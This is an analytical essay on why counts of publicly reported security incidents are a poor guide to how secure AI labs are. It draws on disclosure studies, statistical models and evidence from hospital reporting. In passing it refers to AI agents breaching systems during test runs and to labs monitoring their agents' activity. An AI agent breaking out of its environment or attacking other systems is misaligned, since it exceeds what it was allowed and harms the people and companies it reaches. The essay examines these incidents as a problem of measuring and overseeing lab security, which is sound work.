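An intrusion can last longer than the victim keeps its logs. Mandiant gives 90 days as the standard retention period. If an attacker has been inside for 393 days when the intrusion is discovered, the logs from roughly the first ten months are gone, and with them the best evidence of how the attacker got in and what they took. Some attackers also delete logs. Missing logs usually make an incident look smaller than it was, but they can also make it look larger. Mandiant points out that a company that cannot establish the extent of a theft may have to assume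 the worst and disclose that.

Many ordinary organisations keep no record of their security incidents. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), found that 62 percent of businesses that had identified a breach or attack kept an internal record of it. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* describes a random sample of 2,112 businesses, surveyed between August and December 2025. Because the sample is random, the figures don't depend on who hired an investigator or who got into the news. But we can learn little about labs directly from the survey, since about half of the affected businesses had experienced only phishing (fraudulent messages), and the median cost of even the most disruptive breach was zero. A leading lab surely keeps better records of its serious incidents, but it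 may not do so for minor ones, which are often the ones that would reveal a pattern.

Lawyers may prefer that a company write little down, because an opponent in a lawsuit can demand its internal reports. Insurers could push companies to document more. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require structured forensic reports before settling major claims involving AI agents, which suggests that such reports are not yet routine.

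### Disclosure

Companies seem to withhold the more serious attacks. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, compared attacks that listed companies had disclosed voluntarily with attacks that they had withheld and outsiders later discovered. They used the fall in the share price as a proxy for the damage. Their own summary of the study, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), covers attacks between 2010 and 2015 and gives these average falls:

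| | Company disclosed the attack immediately | Company withheld it and outsiders discovered it |
|---|---|---|
| Three days after the news | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| One month after the news | 0.72% | 3.56% |

The withheld attacks were also more severe on two other measures: the companies' own damage estimates, and an index based on the type of data, the number of records and the source of the breach. These results partly answer the objection that investors may have been punishing the secrecy as well as the attack.

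A harder objection to answer is that the withheld group contains only attacks that outsiders eventually found. Outsiders are probably more likely to find a large theft than a small one, so the attacks that were never found may be milder than the ones in the study. The result is therefore good evidence that companies hide some serious attacks, but weaker evidence that the typical hidden attack is serious.

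In the same paper's model, managers disclose an attack once there is about a 40 percent chance that investors already believe it has happened, and otherwise stay silent. If labs behave similarly, they will mostly disclose incidents that were likely to come out anyway. If a foreign state quietly copied a lab's model weights, outsiders would have almost no reason to suspect it, so the paper's model predicts that the lab would keep the theft secret. Labs may not always behave this way. Anthropic published breaches that some of the victims had not noticed, although it looked for them only after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to.

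CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests that when companies stay silent about an attack, their usual stated reason, that it was immaterial, tends to cover for fear of lawsuits. But the risk of lawsuits also makes concealment more expensive, which would explain why the companies that disclosed attacks were more likely to be in high-tech industries, used there as a sign of high litigation risk. These companies also tended to have stronger corporate governance and more analysts following them. So a company with no disclosed attacks may be secure, or it may have weak governance and few analysts following it.

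The British survey gives a rough idea of how many incidents organisations keep to themselves. Among businesses that had identified a breach or attack, 81 percent said they had informed their directors, but only 40 percent had reported their most disruptive one to anybody outside. For charities, the latter figure was 36 percent. DSIT asked about reporting rather than publication, and a call to the bank or the police would presumably count, so the share that reached the public must be smaller still. The question also covered only each organisation's most disruptive incident, and lesser ones probably went unreported more often.

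Outside researchers can reveal security flaws that a company does not, but whether they do may depend partly on whether the company has a channel for reporting them. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 96 (36 percent) had no such channel. The companies with the clearest policies on AI flaws were typically those that develop models, so the large labs are probably better than this average. It isn't obvious whether a reporting channel leads to more flaws becoming public or fewer. It brings more flaws to the company's attention, but privately, while a researcher without a channel may either give up or publish.

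### Press coverage

News organisations report only some of the incidents they hear about. Mengesha and colleagues judge that an AI incident is most likely to enter the public record when it is sudden, dramatic and new, and when it harms an identifiable English-speaking victim who complains. Slow or diffuse harm with no obvious claimant mostly goes unrecorded. At AI labs, a bugged conference room is therefore more likely to become public than years of staff complaints about who could read internal documents.

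Press attention also favours subjects other than lab security. Piao and colleagues looked at 320 public incidents involving AI companies up to the end of 2024 and found that most concerned harmful content rather than technical vulnerabilities. Attention also shifts over time. After the Hugging Face attack made agent-caused breaches newsworthy, reporters asked about them and labs searched for them.

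Failed attacks are one of two kinds of event that rarely reach the press, whatever topics are in fashion. Mengesha and colleagues observe that attackers do not announce what they are attempting and nobody reports the attempts that fail. When Mengesha's team applied its method to cyberattacks, it could not tell whether the harm per attack was rising or falling. The public hears about labs' defences almost only when they fail, which makes the labs look less secure than they are.

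The other is an incident that a government wants to keep secret. Mengesha and colleagues mention terrorism cases that authorities suppress for reasons of national security. An intelligence agency that learned of a foreign theft from a lab might well keep it secret too, to protect its sources. This secrecy makes labs look more secure than they are. Since the two biases work in opposite directions and nobody has measured either, the public record could make labs look either less secure or more secure overall than they are.

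### Are large labs too closely watched to keep secrets?

Serious incidents at the best-known labs may well come out sooner or later, because reporters cover these companies daily, thousands of people have worked at them, and researchers look for flaws in their products. CLS Blue Sky Blog gives examples from other industries of breaches that came out before the company disclosed them. Customers and card companies revealed the theft of card data from the US retailer Target before it confirmed the breach. The hackers who stole 6.5 million encrypted passwords from LinkedIn published them, hoping other hackers would help crack them. The finding that closely followed companies disclose more also supports this view, since few are followed more closely than OpenAI or Google.

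But this argument holds only if somebody outside the lab knows about the incident and has a reason to talk. There is usually such a person for some kinds of incident but nobody for others. The table gives a rough judgement for each kind.

| Kind of incident | Who besides the lab might reveal it | Likely bias in the public record |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of customer data | Customers, or criminals selling the data | Over-represented |
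| Extortion | The attacker | Over-represented |
| Database left open to the internet | Researchers | Over-represented |
| Insider theft that leads to charges | Prosecutors | Over-represented |
| Insider theft that ends in a quiet dismissal | Colleagues | Under-represented |
| Agent-caused breach | The victim, if it notices | Over-represented if the victim notices, otherwise under-represented |
| Theft of research secrets by a spy | Colleagues, if the lab tells them | Under-represented |
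| Copying of model weights by a state | Perhaps an intelligence agency | Heavily under-represented |
| Failed attack or other near miss | Almost nobody | Nearly absent |

Even when someone who knows about an incident could talk, it may take a long time to become public, as OpenAI's forum break-in did. Leaks are a fairly good safeguard against a lab hiding a large incident forever, but they are of little use to anyone who has to judge the lab this year.

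The public record is least reliable for the theft of model weights by a state. Both the thief and the lab want to keep the theft secret, no customer loses anything, and the few employees who know may be under legal orders to keep quiet. The fact that no such theft is on the public record is therefore only weak evidence that none has occurred. By contrast, if criminals had stolen a leading lab's weights and demanded money for them, there is a good chance that the public would have heard, because such criminals get their leverage by threatening to publish.

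### Labs that look harder find more

The filters also distort comparisons between labs by making the more diligent ones look less secure. Suppose a lab monitors a random 20 percent of its agents' activity, then starts monitoring all of it. If the agents behave as before, the lab should detect about five times as many one-off incidents. If it also publishes what it finds, its security will seem to news readers to be getting much worse.

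Anthropic found the four breaches it published by going back through its own records. OpenAI has cautioned that its reports of misbehaving models "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs" (quoted in Lemieux and Abouzeid). A lab that expects readers to ignore such warnings has a reason to search less, or to publish less of what it finds.

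## What can be inferred from how many incidents a lab has had?

The number of public incidents at a lab depends on how often people attack it and how much of what happens comes out, as well as on how good its defences are. A simple model separates these influences:

expected public incidents = exposure × chance that an attack succeeds × detection rate × disclosure rate

Exposure here means the number of serious attempts on the lab in a year, which grows with how much the lab has that is worth stealing and how many people want it. For breaches caused by AI agents, exposure is the number of runs in which an agent could get out. The detection rate is the share of incidents that the lab or anyone else notices, and the disclosure rate is the share of detected incidents that become public, including through leaks.

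Most of this model is standard. The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Cyber Risk Management Framework* (2025), a scheme for estimating companies' cyber risk, splits the frequency of losses into how often threats arise and how susceptible the organisation is to them. Mengesha and colleagues add that raw incident counts also depend on how likely people are to observe and report an incident. The model above treats observing and reporting as separate factors, because a lab can be good at noticing incidents but rarely report them.

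The chance that an attack succeeds is the only factor in the incident count that entirely reflects the lab's security. Detection reflects it partly, since noticing intruders is part of defending against them, but outsiders also notice some incidents. If a lab halves the chance that an attack succeeds and doubles its detection rate, it has improved in both respects, but its expected number of public incidents stays the same.

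The number of public incidents depends on how many attacks are attempted, how often they succeed, how often successes are detected and how often detected incidents are disclosed. One lab could have eight public incidents from 2,000 attempts if 1 percent succeed, 80 percent of the successes are detected and half of those are disclosed. Another could have eight from 1,000 attempts if 4 percent succeed, 40 percent of the successes are detected and half of those are disclosed. The second lab's defences fail four times as often. To work out any one of the four factors from the count, an outsider needs estimates of the other three. Without them, the count shows only that at least eight incidents happened.

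### How the less secure lab can look safer

Suppose two labs each face 2,000 serious attempts a year. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 2% |
| Incidents | 20 | 40 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 30% |
| Detected incidents | 16 | 12 |
| Disclosure rate | 50% | 25% |
| Public incidents | 8 | 3 |

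Lab B's defences fail twice as often as Lab A's, and it misses most of its incidents. But it has fewer than half as many public incidents, so anyone ranking the two labs by news reports would wrongly conclude that Lab B is more secure.

This reversal happens because an incident at Lab A is more than five times as likely to become public as one at Lab B (40 percent against 7.5 percent), while Lab B has only twice as many incidents. If Lab B had ten times as many, the count would rank the labs correctly. Whether counts are useful for ranking real labs therefore depends on whether security or openness varies more between them.

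Labs seem to vary a lot in how open they are, since Anthropic and Google made opposite decisions about very similar breaches. Nobody has published comparable figures on how often attacks succeed at each lab, so we can't say whether security varies more than openness. Until someone does, I would not conclude much from one lab having two or three times as many public incidents as another.

### How much of the difference is chance

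Even if two labs were equally open, one year's counts would be a weak basis for comparing them. If incidents happen independently and at a steady average rate, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution. A lab with 3 public incidents in a year could then plausibly have a long-run average anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 (the exact 95 percent interval), and a lab with 8 could have one from about 3.5 to 15.8. These ranges overlap widely. If both labs had the same average, 11 incidents would be split at least as unevenly as 8 to 3 about 23 percent of the time.

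More years of data reduce the noise but not the bias. After ten years at the same rates, Lab A would have about 80 public incidents and Lab B about 30, with intervals of roughly 63 to 100 and 20 to 43. An observer could then be confident that Lab A has more public incidents, but would also be more confident in the wrong conclusion that Lab B is more secure.

Real counts also vary more than the Poisson model implies, because incidents cluster, as those from Irregular's test environments did. Nine incidents with three underlying causes are roughly as informative as three independent incidents.

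Changes in which organisations report incidents can affect the count more than anything else. Mengesha and colleagues looked at figures from Verizon, a telecoms company that pools breach data from investigators, insurers and police. Recorded breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, a drop far too big for Poisson noise alone to explain, while those across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. They concluded that the fall probably came from noise and from changes in which organisations contributed data, and declined to say whether the large firms had become safer.

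### What silence shows

Many labs go a whole year without a public incident. Bayes' rule, which describes how to update a belief on new evidence, is a way to work out how reassuring that is. The calculation compares how likely such a year would be if the lab were fairly secure with how likely it would be if the lab were not.

Suppose a lab averages either 2 or 10 incidents a year. If each incident has a 10 percent chance of becoming public, the lab would average 0.2 public incidents a year at the lower rate and 1 at the higher rate. The chance of a year with no public incidents is then 82 percent at the lower rate and 37 percent at the higher rate, so such a year is about 2.2 times as likely at the lower rate. The table repeats the calculation for other chances of publication. Its last column is for someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely.

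| Chance that an incident becomes public | Chance of silence with 2 incidents a year | Chance of silence with 10 incidents a year | Silence favours the safer lab by | Resulting confidence that the lab is the safer one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 90% | 1.1 to 1 | 52% |
| 3% | 94% | 74% | 1.3 to 1 | 56% |
| 10% | 82% | 37% | 2.2 to 1 | 69% |
| 30% | 55% | 5% | 11 to 1 | 92% |
| 90% | 17% | 0.01% | 1,300 to 1 | 99.9% |

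A year without public reports is strong evidence that no incident occurred only if an incident would probably have been made public. Extortion by criminals probably belongs near the bottom of the table, where publication is likely. The 1 percent row may well be closer to the truth for spies copying model weights, so a year without reports of such theft should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether it happened.

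Actual publication rates are hard to find. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018) cites industry estimates from 2012 that companies publicly report only 3 to 30 percent of breaches. At those rates, the safer lab would be between 1.3 and 11 times as likely as the other to have no publicly reported incidents, which is too wide a range to be of much use. The estimates are also old and cover companies in general, not AI labs specifically.

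The table assumes that both kinds of lab are equally open. If an incident instead had a 90 percent chance of becoming public at the safer lab and a 10 percent chance at the less safe one, the safer lab would average 1.8 public incidents a year and the other 1. A year with no public incidents would then be evidence, by 2.2 to 1, that a lab was the *less* safe kind, exactly reversing the earlier result.

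A longer period without reported incidents is more informative. If each incident has a 10 percent chance of being published, three years without a report are as informative as one year at a 30 percent chance. This holds if the lab's defences, attackers and openness stay the same, which is a strong assumption for an AI lab over three years.

### Why security spending can look harmful

Leaving out exposure causes a different error, which researchers have often found in data on ordinary companies. In a survey of cyber risk studies, Woods and Böhme (2021) show that simple statistical analyses can associate more security spending, or more diligent software updating, with *higher* rates of compromise.

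An invented example shows how a better-defended organization can have more incidents. A bank faces 1,000 attacks a year and spends heavily on security, so only 1 percent succeed. A furniture shop faces 100 attacks and spends almost nothing, so 4 percent succeed. The bank has ten incidents and the shop has four. Someone who plotted incidents against spending would conclude that security spending causes incidents, although the bank might have had 40 without it.

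Timing can also mislead. Many companies increase their security budgets after a breach, so data that doesn't show which came first will show spending and breaches rising together. In *Security Economics*, a guide to the field, Moore (2024) cites a study that controlled for industry and the timing of the investment, and found that companies with more countermeasures had fewer incidents.

Woods and Böhme address the problem with a causal model in which threats, exposure and the level of security together determine whether a company is compromised. Researchers can't observe the level of security directly, so they estimate it from several imperfect indicators, such as which controls a company has adopted or how many of its network ports are open to the internet. Moore describes one study of web-hosting providers that combined 15 such indicators. Woods and Böhme find that security does help explain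 who gets compromised once studies account for threats and exposure, especially in studies that use more than one indicator.

Even so, exposure seems to matter more. In *Quantifying Cyber Risk*, a seminar on the same work, Böhme (2021) reported that indicators of exposure explain more of the variation between organisations than indicators of preventive security do. If this holds for AI labs, much of the difference between OpenAI's long public record of incidents and a small lab's short one may be because OpenAI has more products, staff and enemies.

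The number of incidents can rise while the rate per unit of exposure falls. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars in the United States, whose reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. The cars also drove over three times as far, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The 2025 mileage is partly extrapolated from one operator's figures, but only a large error would reverse the result.

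Car crashes can be counted per mile driven, but there is no obvious equivalent for security incidents at labs. Nobody outside a lab knows how many people tried to break in, and the lab knows only about the attempts it noticed.

Breaches caused by AI agents are a more promising basis for inference, because a lab can count its agents' runs and calculate an incident rate. But the rate depends heavily on which runs are counted, so a lab that wanted to look good could quote the lowest one. Anthropic's first review found one incident per 47,000 test runs, while its wider search found one per 120 million transcripts. The first rate is more relevant for judging how safely Anthropic ran its hacking tests, because most of the transcripts in the wider search probably gave the model little opportunity to break into anything.

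### Estimating the incidents nobody published

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count animals they mostly can't see. They use capture-recapture, which estimates a total from the overlap between two samples. As *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains, biologists catch and tag some animals, release them, then catch a second batch. The share of the second batch with tags should roughly equal the share of the whole population caught the first time. Researchers have also used the method to estimate how many faults remain in a large piece of software. Studies cited in *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) apply it to heroin users and unreported road deaths.

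For a lab, the two samples could be lists of incidents. Suppose the lab's own log contains 20 agent-caused breaches, outside researchers independently find 15, and 10 are on both lists. The log contains two-thirds of the breaches the researchers found, so it presumably contains about two-thirds of all breaches, which means the total is about 30. The two lists together contain 25 different breaches, so there are about five that nobody has found.

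The estimate depends on the assumption that the two lists are independent. If the researchers had learned of some breaches from the lab's announcements, the overlap would be too large and the estimate too low. For example, if all 15 of their breaches were also in the log, the estimated total would fall to 20, and the log would look complete. If the researchers had instead avoided cases the lab had already announced, the overlap would be too small. An overlap of five breaches would raise the estimate to 60.

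Even if nobody copies, lists can be dependent because some breaches are harder for everyone to find. Suppose there were 60 breaches, 30 noisy ones and 30 so quiet that neither the lab nor the researchers could have found them. If the lists were independent samples of the noisy breaches, they could overlap exactly as in the original example. The estimate would again be 30, which is right for the noisy breaches but leaves out all the quiet ones. This is the most serious limitation for lab security, because skilled spies try to avoid being detected by anyone.

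Existing databases of AI incidents are poorly suited to the method. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the AI Incident Database, with 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's monitor, with 9,218, probably draw on many of the same news reports. A large overlap between them would therefore mostly reflect their shared sources. The OECD's monitor can also split one event into several entries when articles about it appear more than four days apart, which makes it harder to match incidents across the two databases.

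Comparing sources is more useful when they collect reports in different ways. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) compared a large public database of breaches with reports to the US health department, and found 730 health department entries that the database lacked. Such a comparison reveals gaps even when the lists aren't independent enough to estimate the total number of incidents.

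With three or more lists, statisticians can try to model the dependence between them, though this needs a lot of data. *Multiple Systems Estimation for Sparse Capture Data* (2019) analyses six lists of modern slavery victims in the UK, from sources such as police forces, charities and local authorities. Two of the 15 pairs of lists had no victims in common, so the simple formula would divide by zero for those pairs. Lists of serious incidents at a single lab would be far shorter. If one list had four incidents and another had three, an overlap of one would imply a total of 12, while an overlap of two would imply 6.

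### A leaked contact list counts the same as stolen weights

A count also ignores how bad each incident was. If one lab leaks ten contact lists and another loses the weights of its best model once, the first has ten times as many incidents, but hardly anyone would consider its losses worse. The FAIR framework keeps the size of a loss separate from its frequency for this reason. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* argues that policymakers should measure security mainly by the harm that incidents cause, rather than by internal attributes such as how many vulnerabilities an organisation has found.

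Adding up harm can also mislead, because a few entries can dominate the total. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 2 entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. The harm described in those entries rose by a factor of at least 5,000, almost entirely because two of the 2025 entries covered large numbers of users. The team's best estimate from usage data was that such conversations had increased by a factor of about 1.7.

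Often nobody knows how large an incident was. The baseline method in *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* assumes that a breach of unknown size was as large as the median known breach of its type. This could easily be too low if companies are more reluctant to disclose the size of their worst breaches. Hidden harm can sometimes be estimated along with hidden incidents. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026), for example, uses overlapping reporting systems to estimate both the number of unrecorded incidents and the deaths in them. The harm from security incidents is harder to total than deaths, because there is no agreed way to add a stolen research secret to a leaked email address.

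The harm an incident did is also different from how weak the lab's defences were. An incompetent intruder might reach the weight store but fail to copy anything, which would reveal a serious weakness while causing almost no harm. An investor may reasonably weight incidents by what they cost, but someone judging the lab's defences should weight them by which controls failed and how capable the attacker was.

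Counting incidents is nearly useless for judging a lab's risk of the most serious losses, even if every incident becomes public. Suppose one lab has a 2 percent chance each year of having its model weights stolen and another has a 10 percent chance. If every theft became public, five years without a reported theft would be only about 1.5 times as likely at the safer lab as at the other. If only a tenth of thefts became public, it would be about 1.04 times as likely.

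## Do incident reports track real security or safety in other fields?

Hospitals offer a test of whether incident counts track safety, because a patient's death is recorded whether or not anyone files an incident report. In England, hospitals that reported more incidents had neither higher nor lower death rates than the others. In corporate cybersecurity, signs that outsiders can measure predicted breaches fairly well, but only breaches that became public.

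### English hospitals that report more are neither safer nor more dangerous

Staff in England's National Health Service (NHS) report incidents that harmed a patient, or could have, to a national database. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) analysed 5.9 million of these reports from 148 hospital trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals. About 70 percent of the incidents had caused no harm. The team wanted to know whether the hospital regulator was right to use reporting rates to judge trusts.

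They compared each trust's number of reports per 100 admissions in 2011 with other data on the same trust. The most important comparison was with a risk-adjusted death rate, which is the number of patients who died divided by the number expected given patients' age, illnesses and so on. The table shows some of the correlations. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures rank the trusts identically, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated.

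| Measure compared with a trust's reporting rate | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Staff say the trust encourages reporting | 0.26 | below 0.01 |
| Staff say the trust tells them about incidents | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Staff hear what changed as a result of reports | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Staff say the trust keeps reports confidential | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Staff have seen an incident in the last month | 0.09 | 0.29 |
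| Patients' rating of their care | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Risk-adjusted death rate | −0.01 | 0.91 |
| Negligence claims per bed | −0.15 | 0.12 |
| Staff say the trust punishes people involved in incidents | −0.18 | 0.03 |

The correlation with the death rate is practically zero. With 148 trusts, the margin of error runs from roughly −0.17 to 0.15, so a strong relationship in either direction is very unlikely.

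The staff survey suggests that the reporting rate depends more on how willing staff are to report than on how much goes wrong. Trusts that encouraged reporting reported more and trusts that punished people reported less, but trusts where more staff had seen an incident did not clearly report more. These correlations are weak, and the largest accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in how trusts rank.

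The study's main weakness is its measure of safety. Many hospital deaths have nothing to do with mistakes, and Howell and colleagues cite research in which the risk-adjusted death rate was only weakly related to the share of deaths that were avoidable. Reporting could therefore be related to avoidable harm even if this comparison doesn't show it.

An earlier study reached much the same result. Hutchinson, Young and colleagues (2009), in *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data*, used data from the first years of the same database and found no correlation between high reporting rates and poor outcomes. According to Howell's team, they blamed this on how little hospitals were reporting at the time. But reports rose from 66,931 in 2003–2005 to over a million a year by 2013, and the correlation still did not appear. (Anyone who took that rise as a measure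 of danger would conclude that English hospitals had become catastrophically unsafe.)

Low reporting may still be part of the explanation, because even a million reports a year leave out most of the harm. Howell's team cite a review of patients' case notes at one NHS hospital, which found that the reporting system had picked up only about 5 percent of the errors that harmed patients. In the United States, an official investigation found that hospitals' systems captured 14 percent of the harmful events among patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. At rates this low, a hospital could double its count just by reporting a larger share of its incidents.

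### Is a high reporting rate a good sign?

Many people who work on patient safety regard a high reporting rate as a good sign, as did the National Patient Safety Agency, which set up the database. Its official guidance stated that organisations with high and consistent reporting were more likely to show other features of a strong safety culture, such as high ratings from the NHS Litigation Authority, which handles negligence claims against hospitals (NPSA, 2009). The agency had an interest in encouraging reports, but Hutchinson and colleagues also found that trusts with high reporting rates scored better on safety culture in the staff survey.

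Hospitals that report more incidents have not been shown to harm fewer patients, and some evidence suggests they do not. Howell's team hypothesised that hospitals with lower death rates would report more because they would be better at learning from mistakes, but the data did not support this. *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations* notes that the NHS as a whole had collected over 4 million reports, but long-running studies gave little evidence that care had become safer.

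The tables in Howell's paper show no statistically significant link between how many incidents hospitals reported and how many negligence claims they faced, although hospitals with more reports had fewer claims according to the abstract. The correlation is −0.15, and the link is weaker still in the regression that adjusts for other hospital characteristics (p = 0.49).

So a high reporting rate is modest evidence that hospital staff feel able to report, and no evidence either way about how many patients come to harm. This is still useful for judging a hospital, since one where people are afraid to report will find it hard to fix problems. But a higher rate doesn't justify ranking one hospital above another.

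### Do reports of serious harm say more?

One could count only severe incidents, on the grounds that trivial ones make up most of the total and severe ones are harder to hide. The hospital data give this idea some support.

Trusts that reported more deaths as safety incidents did tend to have higher risk-adjusted death rates, but the evidence is weak. The correlation was 0.16 (p = 0.05), and the paper's table contains 22 correlations, so about one would reach that significance level by chance. Trusts also reported only 688 such deaths in 2011, an average of fewer than five each, so a single extra report could noticeably move a trust's rank.

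The number of reported deaths also depends on which staff are there to report them. Doctors were about three times as likely as other staff to report a death, and trusts with more doctors per bed reported more deaths. That correlation (0.17) is as strong as the one between reported deaths and the death rate. A trust that hired more doctors could therefore report more deaths even though its patients were presumably safer.

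The link between reports of harm and negligence claims is firmer. Trusts with more claims per bed reported more incidents that harmed patients (p = 0.01), although they did not report more incidents overall. Patients decide whether to make a claim, so a hospital cannot keep claims down by reporting less. The effect is fairly small, with one extra claim per 100 beds associated with about 0.09 more harm reports per 100 admissions, when a typical trust had about 1.7. Howell's team also suggest that the link may arise because staff document harm more carefully when they expect the patient to sue.

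Together, these results suggest that reports of serious harm carry a little information about safety that total counts don't, but they fall well short of showing that such reports are a reliable guide. One reason for doubt is that even deaths, which are hard to hide, can go unreported, because somebody has to decide that a death was a safety incident and fill in the form.

### Aviation: a good reputation but little direct comparison

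Aviation is the field people most often cite as proof that reporting works. In a 2021 Wall Street Journal article quoted by Econlib, an economics website, Andy Pasztor credits much of the improvement in US airline safety to a reassessment that began after a series of crashes in the mid-1990s. Regulators, airlines and the pilots' union set up voluntary programmes in which airlines shared incident data and nobody was punished for the mistakes they revealed.

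This may well be right, but it is a before-and-after comparison of a whole industry, and aircraft, training and air traffic control changed over the same years. It also concerns a different question, because reports can make flying safer by revealing hazards that airlines then fix, even if the number of reports from an airline is useless for judging that airline's safety.

NASA runs the best-known US scheme for reporting aviation incidents, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It receives around 100,000 reports a year from pilots, controllers, mechanics and others, according to Hooey's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (2021). Reporting is voluntary and confidential, and staff remove identifying details before a report enters the database. This encourages people to report, but the database wasn't designed for ranking airlines by safety and is poorly suited to it.

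Pilots' reporting also seems to depend on the kind of mistake. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* examined 2,208 voluntary reports from European commercial pilots and found that the number of reports varied with whether the cause was a slip in performance, a bad decision or a broken rule. Chances to learn were especially lacking for incidents caused by bad decisions. The study covered only reported incidents, so it cannot show how much of this pattern comes from pilots leaving incidents out and how much from some mistakes being more common. It also found that confidentiality helps airlines learn from incidents. This fits the NHS survey and Pierobon's argument in *Trusting the Process* (2026) that voluntary schemes depend on staff believing a report will lead to a meaningful response.

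None of these works compares airlines' reporting rates with their accident records. Fatal crashes are so rare that this comparison would be difficult for any single airline. A study would probably have to use less serious events instead, and counts of those also depend on who reports them.

### Predicting company breaches from the outside

Cybersecurity researchers have tried to avoid the problem by measuring companies' networks from the outside and ignoring what the companies report about themselves. In an early and influential attempt, *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Liu, Sarabi and colleagues collected 258 measurements for each organisation.

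Some measurements captured poor management, such as websites with security certificates that browsers don't trust, or mail servers that forward anybody's email. The others came from 11 blacklists of internet addresses seen sending spam, hosting fraudulent pages or scanning other networks for weaknesses. A company whose addresses keep appearing on such lists probably has infected computers that it hasn't noticed or hasn't cleaned up.

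The team then built a statistical model using these measurements and incidents from three public databases, which together held more than 1,000 relevant reports from mid-2013 to the end of 2014. To test whether the model could predict incidents, they trained it on roughly the earlier half and tested it on the later half. At one setting, it flagged 90 percent of the organisations that later had a publicly reported incident and 10 percent of those that did not.

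Despite this impressive accuracy, a flagged organisation can still be unlikely to be breached. If 100 out of 10,000 organisations were going to have a public incident, the model would flag 90 of them, along with 990 of the other 9,900. Only about 8 percent of the flagged organisations would be victims. In the study's data, victims made up far less than 1 percent of organisations. The model is more useful for reassurance, since only about 0.1 percent of the unflagged organisations in this example would have an incident.

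Speed of response mattered more than the amount of trouble. Measurements of how long an organisation's bad spells lasted and how often they recurred contributed about twice as much to the predictions as measurements of how many of its addresses were on the blacklists. The team attributes this to an organisation's people and processes changing more slowly than the threats it faces. This may also be why predictions up to a year ahead were about as good as those one month ahead.

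No single kind of measurement was enough. Signs of poor management were the worst predictors alone, but they added the most when combined with the other categories. This agrees with Woods and Böhme's survey.

The model's biggest weakness is that it predicts publicly reported incidents, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that security incidents are "vastly under reported". To test whether this matters, they randomly relabelled some victims as non-victims, and the results did not change. But real under-reporting isn't random. If stealthy thefts of secrets hardly ever reach a public database, the training data will contain too few of their victims for the model to recognise others like them.

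Most of the incidents were also of a kind AI labs worry about less. Of 656 categorised incidents in the largest database, 368 were attacks on web applications and only 16 were espionage. The team left out insider misuse and physical theft, and they say the method isn't aimed at highly targeted attacks with geopolitical motives.

*Cloudy With a Chance of Breach* reports that its model would have flagged four of the five biggest breaches of 2014. This adds little evidence, because Home Depot's score was exactly at the chosen threshold, Target's was just below it, and the score used for JP Morgan Chase belonged to a company that hosted services for the bank. There was also a commercial interest. Public grants supported the work, but two of the seven authors were affiliated with QuadMetrics, a company that rates organisations' security. Slides on the work by Karir, Liu and colleagues list insurers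 and companies that check their suppliers as possible users.

The model did not use an organisation's past breaches as an input, so we can't learn from it whether one public breach makes another more likely. The closest input was the blacklists, which record small compromises even if the organisation doesn't disclose them. These small compromises did help to predict larger ones.

### What carries over to AI labs

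The hospital result applies most readily to AI labs, because hospitals had nearly every advantage that labs lack. All 148 trusts reported to one database under one definition, and the researchers could divide reports by admissions. If the total number of reports still didn't track death rates, there is little reason to expect a lab's total to be a good guide to its security.

Incident counts might be a better guide for labs than for hospitals. Hospitals in the same health service may not differ much in safety, whereas labs might differ so much in security that their counts would show it, even though some labs are more open than others. Nobody knows whether labs differ that much.

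Repeating Howell's study on labs wouldn't settle the matter either. A study needs about 300 organisations to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.16. With ten labs, only a correlation of about 0.65 or more would be statistically significant, so the study would miss all but a very strong relationship. Labs also change faster than hospitals. There were hardly any public reports of agent-caused breaches before July 2026, and a model trained on incidents from 2024 would have had no examples of them.

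A harder problem is that labs have no equivalent of the death rate. Officials record deaths independently of hospital incident reports, which made it possible to compare the two. The number of known breaches, the obvious measure for labs, can't be used this way because its reliability is what the comparison would test.

The lesson about severe incidents carries over only to those that an outsider has a reason to reveal, such as extortion or an agent's attack on another company. These incidents are probably a better guide to a lab's security than its total incident count. The lesson doesn't carry over to espionage. Although a nurse may be tempted to hide a mistake after making it, spies plan from the start to stay unnoticed, perhaps for a year.

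Measuring from the outside has limits too. Anyone can see a lab's websites and mail servers, but the servers that hold its weights should not be visible. Many labs also rent computing from cloud companies, which makes it hard to measure a lab's network separately. Liu's team had this problem with the defaced website of Mansfield, Ohio, and had to use measurements of the hosting company's entire network. The model was also used on millions of networks, many of them badly neglected. The leading labs can all afford to keep their certificates in order, so such signs of neglect would probably not distinguish between them.

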